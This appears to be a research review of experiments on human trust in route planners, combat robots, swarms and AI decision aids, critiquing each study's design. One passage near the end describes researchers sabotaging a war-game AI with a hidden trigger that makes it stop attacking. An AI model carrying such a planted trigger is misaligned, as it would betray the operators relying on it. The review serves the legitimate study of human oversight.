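De Vries and Midden explain this with the heuristic-systematic model, a theory of persuasion. By default, people judge by simple rules such as "the majority is always right". When a judgment matters and they feel unsure, they also study the evidence. On this account, the stakes made students look closely at the routes. Those who found a regular pattern judged the planner by it, and those who found none went back to relying on other people's opinions. De Vries and Midden accept that their data are not enough to validate the model.

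These experiments come closest to testing predictability separately from accuracy, because the students had no information about accuracy. Students who had heard bad reports about the consistent planners came to trust them more, and students who had heard good reports came to trust them less, so average trust in these planners stayed about the same. Only the random planners lost trust overall. The students set aside other people's opinions, which might have reflected real results, and relied on consistency instead, even though a consistent planner could be consistently slow.

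The paper reports 24 students, but most of its statistical tests imply 32. A more serious problem is that main roads look like a sensible way to cross a city, so students may have responded to how plausible the routes were rather than how consistent they were.

De Vries, van den Berg and Midden (2015), in *Assessing technology in the absence of proof*, addressed this in three further experiments, measuring trust by people's ratings and the credits they staked. Again, only consistent routes overrode other people's opinions. The last experiment also varied how sensible the routes looked. People trusted a planner more when its routes looked sensible, but consistency had largely the same effect either way, so plausibility doesn't explain away the earlier result.

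The researchers recommend designing systems so that new users can infer how they work. This should help people start using a good planner, but it would also raise trust in a bad one if its errors were consistent.

None of this shows that people would use a planner more because its routes were consistent. De Vries and Midden (2008), in *Effect of indirect information on system trust and control allocation*, recorded whether people chose automatic or manual planning, but varied only what people heard about the planner. Favourable evaluations raised trust and unfavourable ones lowered it, but neither changed the choice of mode. Whether a majority or a minority held the opinion made no difference. In a second experiment, where participants could not see the routes, majority support affected both trust and choice of mode. Reputation seems to determine use mainly when people have no other information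 about the planner.

### How accurate traffic information has to be

The US Federal Highway Administration's *Development of Human Factors Guidelines for Advanced Traveler Information Systems* (1998) describes an experiment by Kantowitz, Hanowski and Kantowitz on how accurate traffic information had to be before motorists would trust and use it. The participants were 48 people who regularly drove in Seattle. Each made four simulated trips across seven stretches of road. Drivers chose their roads on a touchscreen map and had to ask about the traffic on each stretch before taking it. A second screen then played a video of the traffic they met.

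Participants began each trip with a possible bonus of $15. They lost some of it for each stretch that was not on the best route, and half of what remained each time they ran into heavy traffic. After every stretch, they rated their trust in the system and their self-confidence from 0 to 100.

The information was always right on the first two trips. On the last two, half of the drivers got wrong information for two of the seven stretches (71% accuracy), and the other half for four (43% accuracy). Trust fell after wrong information and recovered when the information was right again, though less fully in the 43% group. On the last two trips, average trust dropped below self-confidence in the 43% group but not in the 71% group. The researchers recommended that designers aim for more than 71% accuracy.

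The 71% figure is only the higher of the two imperfect accuracy levels they tested, so the true threshold could be well below it. For some systems the threshold could also be above 71%, because every driver first made two trips with perfect information. A poor start can do lasting harm to trust, so a system that was 71% accurate from the first day might not do as well.

*The Effects of Information Accuracy on User Trust and Compliance* (Fox, 1996) proposes a driving-simulator experiment but reports no results. The accuracy of the information would rise from 40% to 100% for one group, fall from 100% to 40% for another, and go up and down for a third. Fox notes that earlier studies of traffic advice had measured either trust or compliance, but not both.

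The highway experiment measured trust and several kinds of behaviour, which did not all change in the same direction. Drivers asked about traffic more often when the information was inaccurate, an average of 34.8 times compared with 27.3, which was reasonable because they had more uncertainty to resolve. If queries count as use, drivers used the system more when they trusted it less. They also kept less closely to the route they had marked on a paper map beforehand, following 48% of it when the information was inaccurate and 65% when it was accurate.

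Their penalties also rose, but this could have happened without any change in how much people depended on the system, as could the falling accuracy in Holland and colleagues' experiment.

Drivers trusted the system about equally after a false warning of heavy traffic (71.3) and after a jam it had failed to report (68.8). This result may not hold on real roads, where drivers who heed a false warning never discover the mistake.

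The result may not carry over to current navigation apps either. The simulated system described the traffic and let the driver choose a road, whereas an app usually gives directions. Later research suggests that inaccuracy reduces compliance more with descriptions than with directions. The kind of description also matters. The Federal Highway Administration report mentions a 1993 experiment by Janssen and Van der Horst in which information about travel times withstood unreliability better than information about delays or queue lengths.

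In another driving simulation, 20 people took directions through a suburb either from a person on a mobile phone or from a display in the car. The directions were 100%, 80% or 60% accurate on different trips. Before they set off, drivers expected to trust the display more than the person. Trust in both fell as accuracy fell. It seemed to fall more steeply for the display, as the "perfect automation" account would predict, but with so few people the difference could be due to chance.

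Drivers made more errors as the directions got worse. They made the most errors on a trip with no directions, but they also answered a telemarketing survey during that trip. Because the survey was a distraction, this result doesn't show that directions with 60% accuracy are better than none.

Drivers may respond less to a reliability figure than to their own experience. *Impact of Device Reliability and Route Exposure on Navigational Performance* tested a navigation aid specified as either 75% or 95% reliable in a simulated drive. The figure had no significant effect on speed, distance, time or success, but performance improved when people repeated the task. All the participants had briefly seen the route beforehand, so they didn't have to rely only on the aid. The experiment also measured performance, so it could have missed a difference in how often people followed the aid.

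### Familiar and unfamiliar cities

The highway experiment also tested whether people treat advice differently on roads they know. Half of the trips were in Seattle, and the rest were in "New City", which used video from other parts of north-west Washington. New City had the same road network rotated by 90 degrees, so network layout could not explain any difference between the two.

Drivers trusted the system equally in both cities but were more confident in themselves in Seattle, their home city (76.6 against 71.7). Even when the information was perfect, they lost more of their bonus in Seattle ($10.34) than in New City ($8.67). They requested traffic information about as often in both cities, so they apparently heard it but used it less in Seattle. This is the expected result if reliance depends on trust minus self-confidence. It is also a clear case of disuse, because the advice they discounted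 was always right. A convoy driver who has patrolled the same district for months is in a similar position to the drivers in Seattle.

The researchers also concluded that inaccurate information did more harm in Seattle, the familiar city. Drivers' trust fell below their self-confidence only there, but their penalties rose less steeply than in New City. The researchers attributed the smaller rise in penalties to the scoring, which capped losses at $13 a trip when the Seattle drivers were already losing over $10. They may be right, but then only the ratings of trust and self-confidence support their conclusion.

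Two earlier experiments produced conflicting results about familiarity. Bonsall and Parry (1991) found that people accepted less advice as they got to know an invented road network. Allen and colleagues (1991) found that familiarity with a real network in southern California made no difference. In an invented network, people learn about the roads and the device at the same time, so Bonsall and Parry's participants may have accepted less advice because they knew the roads better, or because they had learned how often the device was wrong.

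### Checking a plan for trucks

Military planners often have to approve or correct a complete plan produced by software. Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman (2022), in *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, tested this kind of checking for the US Air Force, which was developing tools to plan intelligence-gathering routes. In a civilian equivalent of the task, 247 online participants assigned trucks to delivery regions to earn as much revenue as possible. A long-haul truck could cover three neighbouring regions and a short-haul truck two, and some goods needed refrigerated or hazardous-materials trucks. In each of four scenarios, a different aid recommended a plan, and participants had the figures they needed to check it.

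The aids' accuracy, meaning how close their plans came to the best possible result, was 100%, 80%, 60% or 40%. Participants trusted the perfect aid more than the 40% one, and their rankings of the aids also reflected accuracy. Yet they did significantly worse with each of the imperfect aids than with the perfect one. Frame and colleagues conclude that people calibrated their trust successfully but may have anchored on the faulty plans, meaning that they started from the recommendation and adjusted it too little.

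Calling trust "calibrated" overstates how closely it followed accuracy. In the four scenarios, an aid's accuracy explained 1.5% to 6.5% of the variation in trust, so most of the differences in trust between participants had some other source. Trust also declined over the session regardless of how accurate the aids were.

The evidence that faulty plans did harm is weaker still, because nobody did the task without an aid. Suppose people working alone would reach 70% of the best result. If they scored 90% when checking a perfect plan and 70% when checking a poor one, the poor plan would have done no harm. An unaided group would have shown whether the perfect aid raised scores or the faulty ones lowered them. Without one, the researchers have little basis for their warning that any aid well short of 100% accuracy may be harmful.

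Participants who said they knew a lot about route planning trusted the aids more and performed worse, though the correlations were modest (0.23 and -0.23). In contrast, the Seattle drivers' local knowledge had made them more confident in themselves without changing their trust in the system. Frame and colleagues suggest that overtrust led the self-described experts to accept bad plans. Careless participants could also produce the same correlations by rating everything highly and leaving the plan unchanged.

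These participants encountered each aid once, whereas professional planners, such as the logistics experts interviewed for *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025), work with the same system over a long period.

### Choosing a road for a convoy

An aid can also explain its advice. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, a US Army report, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) had people supervise a simulated convoy of three vehicles while watching for targets. When trouble threatened the planned route, a software agent called RoboLeader suggested another. Its suggestions were sometimes wrong. The researchers varied how much of its reasoning the agent showed and measured complacency by how often people accepted a wrong suggestion.

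In the first experiment, participants had information only about their current route. Seeing the agent's reasoning made them less complacent. But when they also saw further information that made the situation ambiguous, complacency rose again, performance fell, and trust was less well calibrated. In the second experiment, participants also had information about the suggested route. The agent's reasoning then had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more.

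In the first experiment, the reasoning may have mainly supplied facts about the alternative. Participants who knew nothing about the suggested road and saw no reasons for taking it had little basis for rejecting it. Calling that complacency seems harsh, because the word implies that they could have checked and didn't. In the second experiment, participants could consult the facts themselves, so an explanation had less to add.

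RoboLeader's explanations also differed from those in the Fort Sill experiments. They gave reasons for the particular route under discussion, so a participant could use them to judge that suggestion. The Fort Sill explanations covered why an aid might make errors in general, and they raised students' trust even when it was undeserved.

In another convoy task, the advice came from two sources that disagreed. Pearson, Welk and colleagues (2016), in *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids*, asked 126 students to choose the safest of three routes through a hostile city. A computer map of enemy territory and past bomb sites favoured one route. An intelligence officer on video, using separate information, recommended another, and neither source supported the third.

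Students who thought the situation was riskier trusted the officer more, and students who reported a heavier workload trusted the map less. But neither perceived risk nor workload was significantly related to which source they followed, and the numbers who followed the officer and the map did not differ significantly.

Lyons and Stokes used the same materials with 40 people in 2012 and found that participants relied more on the automated tool when the risk was higher. Pearson and colleagues suggest that the two results may differ because trust and reliance are different. A more basic difference is that Lyons and Stokes varied the risk, whereas Pearson's group asked students, after they had chosen a route, how risky the task had felt. Students also rated their trust after choosing, so a student who had followed the officer might have reported trusting him partly to justify the choice.

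Pearson and colleagues also acknowledge that their map was not true automation, because it showed the dangers but left students to see which route had the fewest. Each student made one decision, without knowing how often the map or the officer had been right before. The experiment therefore measures first impressions of the two sources more than the effect of reliability on trust.

### Planners built on language models

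Two experiments from 2025 tested planners that use large language models, although neither involved roads. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 30 online participants to judge plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. One planner was a conventional search program whose plans were always correct. The others used GPT-4o, and the researchers arranged for half of their plans to be correct, so the experiment doesn't show how well current models plan. One GPT-4o planner provided explanations, and another let participants choose the point from which it would revise its plan.

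Participants saw two plans from each planner and rated their trust from 1 to 7 before and after learning more about the plan.

| Planner | Trust before | Trust after | Plans judged correctly, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional program | 5.68 | 6.27 | 1.76 |
| Language model | 3.97 | 3.85 | 1.52 |
| Language model with revision | 4.12 | 4.45 | 1.38 |

Participants trusted the conventional planner more even before they learned whether its plans were correct. In this task, a careful person can follow the robot's moves one by one and notice errors, such as trying to leave a room it isn't in. The same result would be surprising in a route task like the London one. The effect of correctness on trust may therefore depend on how easily people can check a plan. Revision had no statistically significant effect on trust or judgment, though trust appeared to rise without judgment improving,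 which would be worrying if confirmed.

Explanations made no detectable difference to trust. Participants who received them judged more plans correctly, 1.76 out of 2, which Chen and colleagues treat as a benefit. However, these participants judged the plans after reading explanations that included whether each plan was right or wrong. With the plain language model, participants had to judge beforehand. The improvement could come entirely from being told the answer, and it is odd that it wasn't larger.

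*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested whether people trust an AI agent more when they help it plan or carry out everyday tasks. Of the 121 participants who could change the agent's plans, 104 edited at least one. Helping to plan affected how mentally demanding, rushed and frustrating the work felt, but neither kind of involvement significantly affected the trust people reported.

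## Experiments on combat teams of people and machines

Soldiers in an infantry squad with a robot have to judge its information, as they would with any aid, and also predict whether it will stop at a ditch, follow them into a building or open fire if nobody answers its request. Unlike a route planner, which only suggests a road, the robot moves, changes course and may fire while the soldiers are busy with something else. They can spot a mistake in a suggested route before they follow it, but a robot that turns the wrong way may give away the squad's position before anybody notices.

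Researchers call such a group a mixed-initiative team, meaning that people and machines share a task and each can start, change or hand over parts of it. In *Humans and Autonomy*, a US Army report, Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017) warn that "autonomy" is a misleading word for combat machines, because people keep ultimate control of them all. They compare the software to a soldier under a commander. The software can work out its own courses of action and can swerve to avoid a collision without permission, but its supervisor can take back control in an emergency, for example to stop it firing on friendly troops.

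Ogreten, Lackey and Nicholson (2010), in *Recommended Roles For Uninhabited Team Members Within Mixed-Initiative Combat Teams*, reviewed the main factors that affect trust in automation and recommended roles for the human and non-human members of a team. They started from the view that an operator's trust often determines which tasks designers can automate, and how far. Researchers had already built many mixed-initiative systems on this idea, but Ogreten and colleagues called the results inconclusive. One likely reason is that trust, though it limits what people will hand over to machines, is a poor guide to what they should.

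### A bad robot with recognisable faults

In *Mixed Initiative Team Performance Assessment System (MITPAS) For Training and Operation*, Freedy, De Visser and colleagues (2007) had 12 people aged 18 to 25 control a simulated armed ground robot that had to make a route safe by shooting six attackers. The robot aimed and fired by itself, but the operator could take over and drive it closer to improve its accuracy. Its firing competence was high, medium or low, and each person completed five missions at each level. The researchers trained participants to recognise the signs of each kind of failure and told them to take over only if it would save time.

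At the lowest level, the robot nearly always missed unless the operator stepped in. Operators learned to compensate, so their missions became shorter and their workload fell to about the level they reported with the better robots. With the medium robot, performance hardly improved. Freedy and colleagues concluded that operators adjust better to a robot with distinct behaviour than to one whose behaviour is less clear.

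This is some of the most direct evidence that predictability matters separately from reliability. Operators with the worst robot knew before each shot that it would miss, while those with the medium robot had to guess whether waiting would be quicker than taking over. But the medium robot also wasted less time to begin with, which left less room for improvement. A cleaner test would compare two robots that hit equally often, one of which missed only beyond a known range.

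The order in which people used the robots also mattered. Those who started with the worst one later did more of the driving by hand, even with the better robots. The Dalhousie experiments suggested that a poor start can do lasting harm to ratings of trust, and here the effect appeared in people's behavior. However, with 12 participants and six possible orders, only about two people used the robots in each order.

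### Wrong information and wrong recommendations

A machine that picks a target can do more harm than one that only describes the possible targets. In a 1990 experiment by Crocoll and Coury, participants identified and engaged aircraft with help from an imperfect aid. The aid's errors had worse consequences when it recommended an identification than when it gave only status information and left people to identify the aircraft themselves.

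Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman tested this further in 2007, in a simulated command task that Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007) describe in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*. Participants identified the most dangerous enemy unit on a map and chose a friendly unit to fight it. The researchers compared four kinds of aid, which were right either 80% or 60% of the time.

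| Aid | What it displayed | Accuracy when the aid was right | Accuracy when the aid was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Possible pairings, with distances and similar facts | Improved | No significant drop |
| Low decision support | All pairings, in order of priority | Improved more | Fell sharply |
| Medium decision support | The best three pairings | Improved more still | Fell sharply |
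| High decision support | The best pairing | Improved most | Fell sharply |

Reliable recommendations also made decisions faster. The drop after a wrong recommendation was larger with the 80% reliable aid than with the 60% one.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo explain the difference by what the aid leaves the operator to do. An operator given a list of distances still has to compare the options, and will probably notice if something doesn't fit. With a ranked list, the operator may accept the ranking without looking at the data behind it, and may stop thinking of options the aid left out. They attribute the larger drop at 80% to over-reliance, since people rarely see a good aid fail. But sensible reliance on a better aid would produce the same pattern, as it would have among the Fort Sill students.

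Recommendations can be the better aid overall even if a wrong recommendation does more harm than wrong information. Suppose operators choose correctly 85% of the time with the information aid. With the recommendation aid, they choose correctly 95% of the time when the recommendation is right and 50% when it is wrong. At 80% reliability, the recommendation aid gives 86% correct choices, slightly more than the information aid's 85%. At 60% reliability, it gives only 77%. The two aids break even at a reliability of about 78%, but the recommendation aid would have to be much more reliable than that if a wrong engagement could kill friendly troops.

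Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo advise setting decision automation at a "moderate level" in dangerous work unless it is perfectly reliable, so that the operator contributes to the decision. The experiment only partly supports this advice. Accuracy fell with all three kinds of decision support, even when operators could see every option and made the final choice themselves. Listing more options did not prevent the drop when the aid ranked them, so the results better support leaving out the ranking.

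### Which roles the evidence supports

The best-supported role for a machine is therefore to gather and organise information. Barnes and colleagues also consider filtering information a good candidate for automation, but think that choosing an action with serious consequences usually needs human oversight. They suggest, for example, that software could detect an object and leave a person to judge its significance. The weakness of this division is that filtering can leave out something important. If an enemy unit is missing from the list, the operator has no reason to look for it. Rovira's result is a reason to let people decide from unranked facts, provided they can still see the raw data.

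The division of some roles depends more on time than on trust. Barnes and colleagues would let software keep the vehicles in a convoy at the right distance from each other, because the task is routine, and avoid collisions, because there is no time to ask the operator. For an incoming missile, they describe an arrangement in which the operator can overrule the system until a critical moment, after which it fires automatically. The US Army's THAAD missile-defence system divided the work differently when Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo described it. Software did much of the work of finding and analysing threats and selecting a response, but a person controlled the execution of that response.

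A machine's role can also change during a mission. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) had young adults supervise a simulated drone and ground robot while answering radio messages and watching for movement on a map. Software identified the drone's targets throughout in one condition, and in another only if the operator had been missing too many movements on the map. Both reduced workload and improved awareness of the situation compared with doing everything by hand. Help given only when needed reduced workload more and led operators to notice more of the movements.

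The experiment suggests that an operator's performance is a useful signal for deciding when a machine should take over. Critics of adaptive automation object that a system becomes harder to predict when it changes its own role. An operator who looks up from the radio has to work out whether they or the aid is now identifying targets, and with a weapon involved, a mistake could be dangerous. The experiment doesn't show how reliable the aid needs to be, because it varied when the aid was on rather than how reliable it was.

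### A squad robot that displays its reasoning

A robot can be more predictable if it shows what it is about to do. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) sorts the information a robot can show into three levels. The first covers its current state, goals and plans, the second covers its reasoning and constraints, and the third covers the outcomes it predicts and how uncertain they are.

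Selkowitz and colleagues tested these levels with a simulated robotic mule that carried supplies for an infantry squad and chose its own route to a rally point. Participants watched for threats while monitoring the robot through four versions of its display. When the display included predicted outcomes, participants were better at forecasting the robot's future state and trusted the robot more than with the simpler displays, and their workload did not increase. Adding information about uncertainty made no further difference.

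Few experiments measure predictability this directly, by asking people what the machine will do next. But the same display raised both trust and the accuracy of people's predictions, so the experiment cannot show that better predictions caused the higher trust. The extra detail may have raised trust by making the robot look competent.

Wright, Chen and Lakhmani (2020), in *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction*, studied what happens when a robot working with soldiers makes mistakes. Participants looked out for targets while watching a simulated squad cross a training area. The soldiers always responded correctly to events, but the robot sometimes misread a situation and did the wrong thing. It always displayed its actions, the reasons for them and the expected result, and in some trials also the logic behind its decisions.

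The robot's errors reduced trust whether or not it displayed this extra logic. According to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019), people who had seen an error continued to rate the robot as less reliable even when it made no more errors, and their ratings recovered slowly. For the rest of the trials, they were also less confident in their own ratings than people who had never seen an error. They found the robot less likeable, less intelligent and less safe.

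Lower ratings after one error may be justified. Before the error, an observer could reasonably think that the robot was always right, and a few more successes are not enough to restore that belief. Guo and Yang's equation would also predict a slow recovery. The loss of confidence is more informative, because it suggests that people doubted both the robot and their own ability to predict its behaviour.

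It is less clear who was compared. The laboratory contrasts people who saw an error with people who never did, but Wright and colleagues describe a design in which every participant experienced both the reliable and the unreliable robot. If so, the two groups would differ in this way only until those who began with the reliable robot saw their first error.

The robot gave reasons in every trial, so the experiment compared some explanation with more explanation and doesn't show that explanations are useless. The extra logic raised trust when the robot was collecting or filtering information, the role in which Rovira's participants coped best with errors. However, higher trust in an unreliable robot is not a benefit in itself.

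Neither the errors nor the extra logic affected how many targets participants found, how hard the work felt or how well they understood the situation. The participants were observers who didn't need the robot to find their targets and couldn't overrule it, so the result concerns only trust. A soldier who relied on the robot to carry his ammunition would have more reason to change his behaviour after an error.

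### Robotic combat vehicle crews

The US Army also tested weaponised robotic vehicles with serving soldiers in a 2020 trial at Fort Carson, Colorado, reported in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022). Eight soldiers operated the robotic vehicles and their guns from inside modified armoured vehicles crewed by four others. After training in simulation and in the field, the four robotic-vehicle crews took part in live-fire gunnery, and evaluators scored seven engagements from 0 to 100.

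A crew needed 70 points to qualify in an engagement. Two crews qualified in all seven and a third in six. The fourth, which had the least experience, qualified in only three because it was slow to spot targets and hit them. Altogether the crews qualified in 23 of 28 engagements. Yet their ratings of the robotic vehicles, on a scale from 1 to 7, were low:

| Average rating | Operators | Gunners |
|---|---|---|
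| Intelligent | 2.14 | 3.50 |
| Safe | 1.86 | 3.67 |
| Trustworthy | 1.57 | 3.50 |
| Autonomous | 1.43 | 2.00 |

Brewer and colleagues found that soldiers chose to do many tasks by hand and were slow to take up the new technology, so the crews' good shooting did not come from relying on automation they distrusted. The gunnery scores therefore mostly reflect what people could do with remote-controlled vehicles. They are weak evidence about how well soldiers and autonomous machines perform together, and four crews are too few to establish whether trust and performance are related.

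The soldiers' choice of manual control fits the idea that people reject automation they distrust, but the soldiers also had other reasons. The vehicles had technical faults, and the autonomous mode limited their speed for safety, so a crew that trusted the mode completely could still have switched it off to travel faster. Soldiers also said they were unsure how reliable the systems were, and the equipment may not always have made clear what had gone wrong.

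Another questionnaire, adapted from the one Muir and Moray used for the pasteuriser, covered the 360-degree cameras and similar equipment. Soldiers rated the equipment's competence, dependability and responsibility, and their overall trust in it, from 0 to 100. The operators of the robotic vehicles gave average ratings of 26.1, 26.9, 26.9 and 25.9. In each of the other roles, the four averages were within eight points of each other. Either the equipment was equally poor in every respect, or soldiers gave one general opinion four times, in which case the questionnaire cannot show which quality of a system produces trust.

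The gunners gave the vehicles' autonomous driving low ratings although they hadn't used it themselves. Brewer and colleagues think the operators may have influenced them. In a crew, one person's bad experience can become everyone's opinion, as happened with the London route planners whose users could rely only on what others told them. Experiments with one person and one machine can't detect this effect.

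The researchers also looked for signs of good teamwork in transcripts of four gunnery runs. Words about perception, such as "look" and "saw", made up 6% to 8% of the words spoken in most runs but only about 4% in the run with the lowest score. The researchers suggest that such words might help to measure how well a team is working. But a crew that can't find its targets has less to report seeing, so the lower share could be a result of poor performance and have little to do with trust.

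The Fort Carson study is the only one of these in which serving soldiers controlled real vehicles. Freedy's operators were young adults, most with years of computer game experience, who were probably more comfortable with the controls than with the prospect of combat. However, the soldiers were judging unfinished equipment, so their low ratings may have been well calibrated but are a poor guide to how a crew would treat a mature system.

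### Supervising a swarm

A swarm is a group of robots that coordinate by reacting to their nearest neighbours. An operator can watch what a single robot does, but a swarm's supervisor may see only a moving cloud of dots. In one experiment, 32 people supervised a simulated swarm of drones that searched for objects and recommended whether to collect each one. The researchers varied how reliable the recommendations were. When the recommendations were more reliable, people accepted more of the correct ones but rejected fewer of the wrong ones.

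Trust partly accounted for the effect of reliability on how often people followed the swarm, which is some of the better evidence that trust affects dependence. Trust ratings did not predict what the Army aviators did in the cockpit simulation, perhaps because they were handing over whole tasks, whereas a swarm's supervisor had to accept or reject each recommendation. However, the researchers could set the swarm's reliability but not people's trust in it. Something else that changed with reliability, such as people's estimates of the odds that the swarm was right, could have affected both their trust and how often they followed it.

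In an experiment with 32 participants, *The reliability and transparency bases of trust in human-swarm interaction* (Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass, 2020) varied a swarm's reliability and its transparency, meaning how much information people received about it. Higher trust was associated with more reliance and faster responses, regardless of its source. But trust based on reliability was associated with fewer correct rejections, while trust based on transparency was associated with more. The paper concludes that transparency is most needed when a swarm is reliable, if people are to have a real part in its decisions.

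A single trust rating would not distinguish between two supervisors who trust a swarm equally, one because it is usually right and the other because they can see how it works. Only the second would be likely to catch a bad recommendation. However, people can catch a smaller share of a system's errors and still let fewer through if the system becomes more reliable. For example, if reliability rises from 70% to 90% and the share of wrong recommendations that people reject falls from 80% to 50%, the number of wrong recommendations accepted in 100 decisions falls from six to five.

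These participants judged recommendations, but people who have to assess a whole swarm may go by its appearance. In a search task described in *Models of Trust in Human Control of Swarms*, people based their decisions on the swarm's physical characteristics because they couldn't clearly see how well it was performing. In *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*, an online experiment, people were less willing to rely on a swarm with degraded members, even when the analysis accounted for how many targets it found. This may be good judgment, since a swarm that has lost several drones has fewer to spare. However, the experiment measured only what people intended to do.

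### Interdependence as the alternative target

If higher trust can mean fewer errors caught, designers might reasonably question whether to try to influence trust at all. Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw, who study teamwork between people and robots, argue for concentrating on interdependence, or how team members need each other to do the job. In coactive design, a method they and colleagues published in 2014, designers go through the work step by step and identify who can do each part, who could help, and what the helper would need. They then make sure team members can observe one another, predict what the others will do, and direct them when necessary.

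A crew might send a robotic vehicle to look round a bend. A trust researcher would want to know how strongly the crew believes the vehicle will do this safely. A designer following Johnson and Bradshaw would want the crew to be able to see through the vehicle's camera, know when it is about to stop and call it back. The crew could then use the vehicle even if they trusted it very little, because they would catch most failures in time.

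The trial at Fort Carson supports the objection. More trust would not have repaired the displays or made the autonomous mode faster, and a crew that trusted faulty equipment more might have done worse. The swarm experiment also supports it, because transparency changed how well people caught errors, which the level of trust alone did not reflect.

Interdependence determines what kinds of help are possible, but people still have to decide whether to accept them. Verhagen et al., in *The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Calibration*, distinguish complete independence, complementary independence, optional interdependence and required interdependence. When interdependence is required, neither member can do the job alone, so a soldier who distrusts the robot must either work with it or give up the task. When it is optional, the soldier can refuse. Most of the choices in these experiments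 were optional, including whether to take over the armed robot and whether to accept the swarm's recommendations. A later extension of Johnson and Bradshaw's method accordingly adds each member's competence, each member's willingness and outside circumstances to the analysis of who should depend on whom.

The reply holds only where trust affects what people do, and the evidence for that is stronger for the swarm than for the Army aviators. It therefore makes sense to design the working relationship first, then measure trust to learn why people do or don't use it. If a crew won't use a safe and effective driving mode, a better camera feed may not solve the problem.

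In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) combine the two approaches. They divide trust in a robot into capability, predictability and integrity, the last of which resembles Barber's expectation that people will put others' interests first. They want enough trust for the task, rather than as much as possible. If trust falls short, the team can try to raise it, or can give a person more control so that less trust is needed. For instance, a robot that has to choose between watching a building and helping a civilian escape should pass the decision to a human teammate.

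They plan to estimate trust during the mission, partly from behaviour such as how closely people and robots synchronise their movements, and to adjust the robot accordingly. This would be hardest when a soldier's behaviour does not reflect his trust. An overloaded soldier may stay close to a robot he distrusts because it is carrying his water, and software that counted this as trust would give the robot more freedom at the wrong time.

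## Experiments with AI decision aids

Most of the aids in the experiments so far made errors that someone could describe in advance. An instructor can tell soldiers that a contrast detector confuses bushes with uniforms. A learned system learns its behaviour from examples, so nobody writes down the conditions in which it will fail. A network trained on photographs might miss tanks in snow because few of the photographs showed any, and its developers may not find this out until the network misses one. Users then have to discover any pattern in the errors themselves.

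### Learning where an aid fails

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested whether people can learn an AI's error boundary, the division between the cases it gets right and the cases it gets wrong. Online workers watched objects pass along a simulated assembly line and decided which were defective, with recommendations from an AI called Marvin. They could accept a recommendation or press a button that computed the right answer. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. The researchers had decided at random which kinds of object were defective, so workers could not judge the objects themselves and could score well only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

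An AI's error boundary is simple if a short rule describes when the AI is wrong. In one version of the experiment, an AI called Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One worker learned to reject Marvin's advice on small red circles but kept losing money on small blue ones. She learned to reject its advice on those too, then made another mistake with a red one, and only after that treated all small circles alike. She made most of her mistakes in the first 45 rounds.

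Workers scored lower when Marvin failed on two kinds of object, such as red squares and small circles, or when the objects had more features to track. But scores rose when a single rule describing Marvin's failures had more conditions, such as "small red circles" instead of "small circles". The researchers attributed this to the errors being more specific.

The researchers then made the boundary partly random, so Marvin might be right about a few small circles or wrong about a few other objects.

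| Error rate on objects covered by the rule | Error rate on all other objects | Average gain from accepting advice on the others | Did workers learn when to accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 4 cents | Yes |
| 85% | 0% | 4 cents | Yes |
| 70% | 0% | 4 cents | Yes, with more difficulty |
| 85% | 15% | 1 cent | Hardly |

In the last version, the share of workers who made the best choice stayed close to 50% throughout. Bansal and colleagues conclude that people struggle to learn a boundary when errors occur on both sides of it. The payments, shown in the third column, may be another reason. Accepting advice on the other objects earned 4 cents 85% of the time and lost 16 cents 15% of the time, an average gain of one cent. A worker who always pressed the button therefore lost almost nothing, so the result doesn't show whether workers couldn't learn the boundary or had little reason to try.

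The researchers also discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who weren't trying. This probably removed some who had tried and failed, which would make boundaries look easier to learn than they are. The paper describes accepting advice as trusting Marvin, but the researchers measured compliance and earnings, and workers did not rate their trust.

A formula determined Marvin's errors, so it was not a learned system either. Bansal and colleagues give three reasons why a learned system's error boundary would look random to its user. Training may sacrifice accuracy on some unusual cases to keep the model simple. The outcome may depend on something missing from the data. Or the model and the user may have different information. For example, two patients with the same age and blood pressure may look identical to a doctor, while the model treats them differently because of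 a laboratory trend the doctor hasn't seen. Showing the user more features can solve only this last problem, and it makes the boundary harder to learn.

People who learn when an AI fails can use that knowledge to prevent failures, as well as to decide when to accept its advice. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), a paper from a US research programme on explainable AI, describes a war game in which the researchers had sabotaged the AI so that in certain situations it stopped attacking and just walked towards the enemy. One trigger was an enemy in the bottom left of the map while the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this could draw the enemy out of that corner and keep using the AI. The paper suggests that a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI may make a better teammate than a more capable one. This is a reasonable inference from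 the game, but a direct test would have to compare a weaker, consistent AI with a stronger, erratic one.

### Updates that break expectations

What users have learned about an aid's errors can hurt performance when the aid changes. In another 2019 experiment on the same platform, Bansal's group updated the AI at round 75. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* reports that the team's performance fell when the update conflicted with what users had learned, and that this could happen even when the new version was more accurate.

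The assembly-line payments illustrate this. Suppose Marvin is wrong about 20 small circles in every 100 objects and right about everything else. After an update, it is right about small circles but wrong about ten large squares.

| Worker | Earnings per 100 objects before the update | Just after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts all advice | $0.00 | $2.00 |
| Has learned to reject advice on small circles | $3.20 | $1.20 |

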